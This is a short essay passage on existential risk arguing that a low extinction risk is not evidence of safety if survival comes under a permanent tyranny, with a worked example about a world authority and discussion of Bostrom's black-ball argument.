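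Someone who measured only extinction risk would mistake a permanent tyranny that prevented extinction for the successful end of a time of perils. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction this century but, if it survives, will be safe and have a good future. A world authority could remove the risk immediately, but there is a 30% chance that it would become a permanent tyranny that made the future worthless. Creating it would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 100% but lower the chance of a good future from 80% to 70%.

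But if the 20% risk would otherwise continue for three centuries, the chance of a good future without the authority would be only about 51%, and the authority would be worth the danger of tyranny. The decision depends on how long the risk would last and on how likely the authority is to go wrong, and there is little evidence about either.

Limiting what the authority controls would make a bad lock-in less likely. Bostrom says that protection against black balls requires only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. People could otherwise remain free to change their laws, customs and aims. But he also says that, for the sole purpose of preventing devastation, domination by one superpower would be enough, and the authority would not have to use fully legitimate means. An authority that began that way might be hard to keep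 within its limits.

A thousand years after taking power, a tyranny could have the same record of survival as a free world. A low risk of extinction is therefore evidence of safety only if the surviving world is worth having or people can still improve it.
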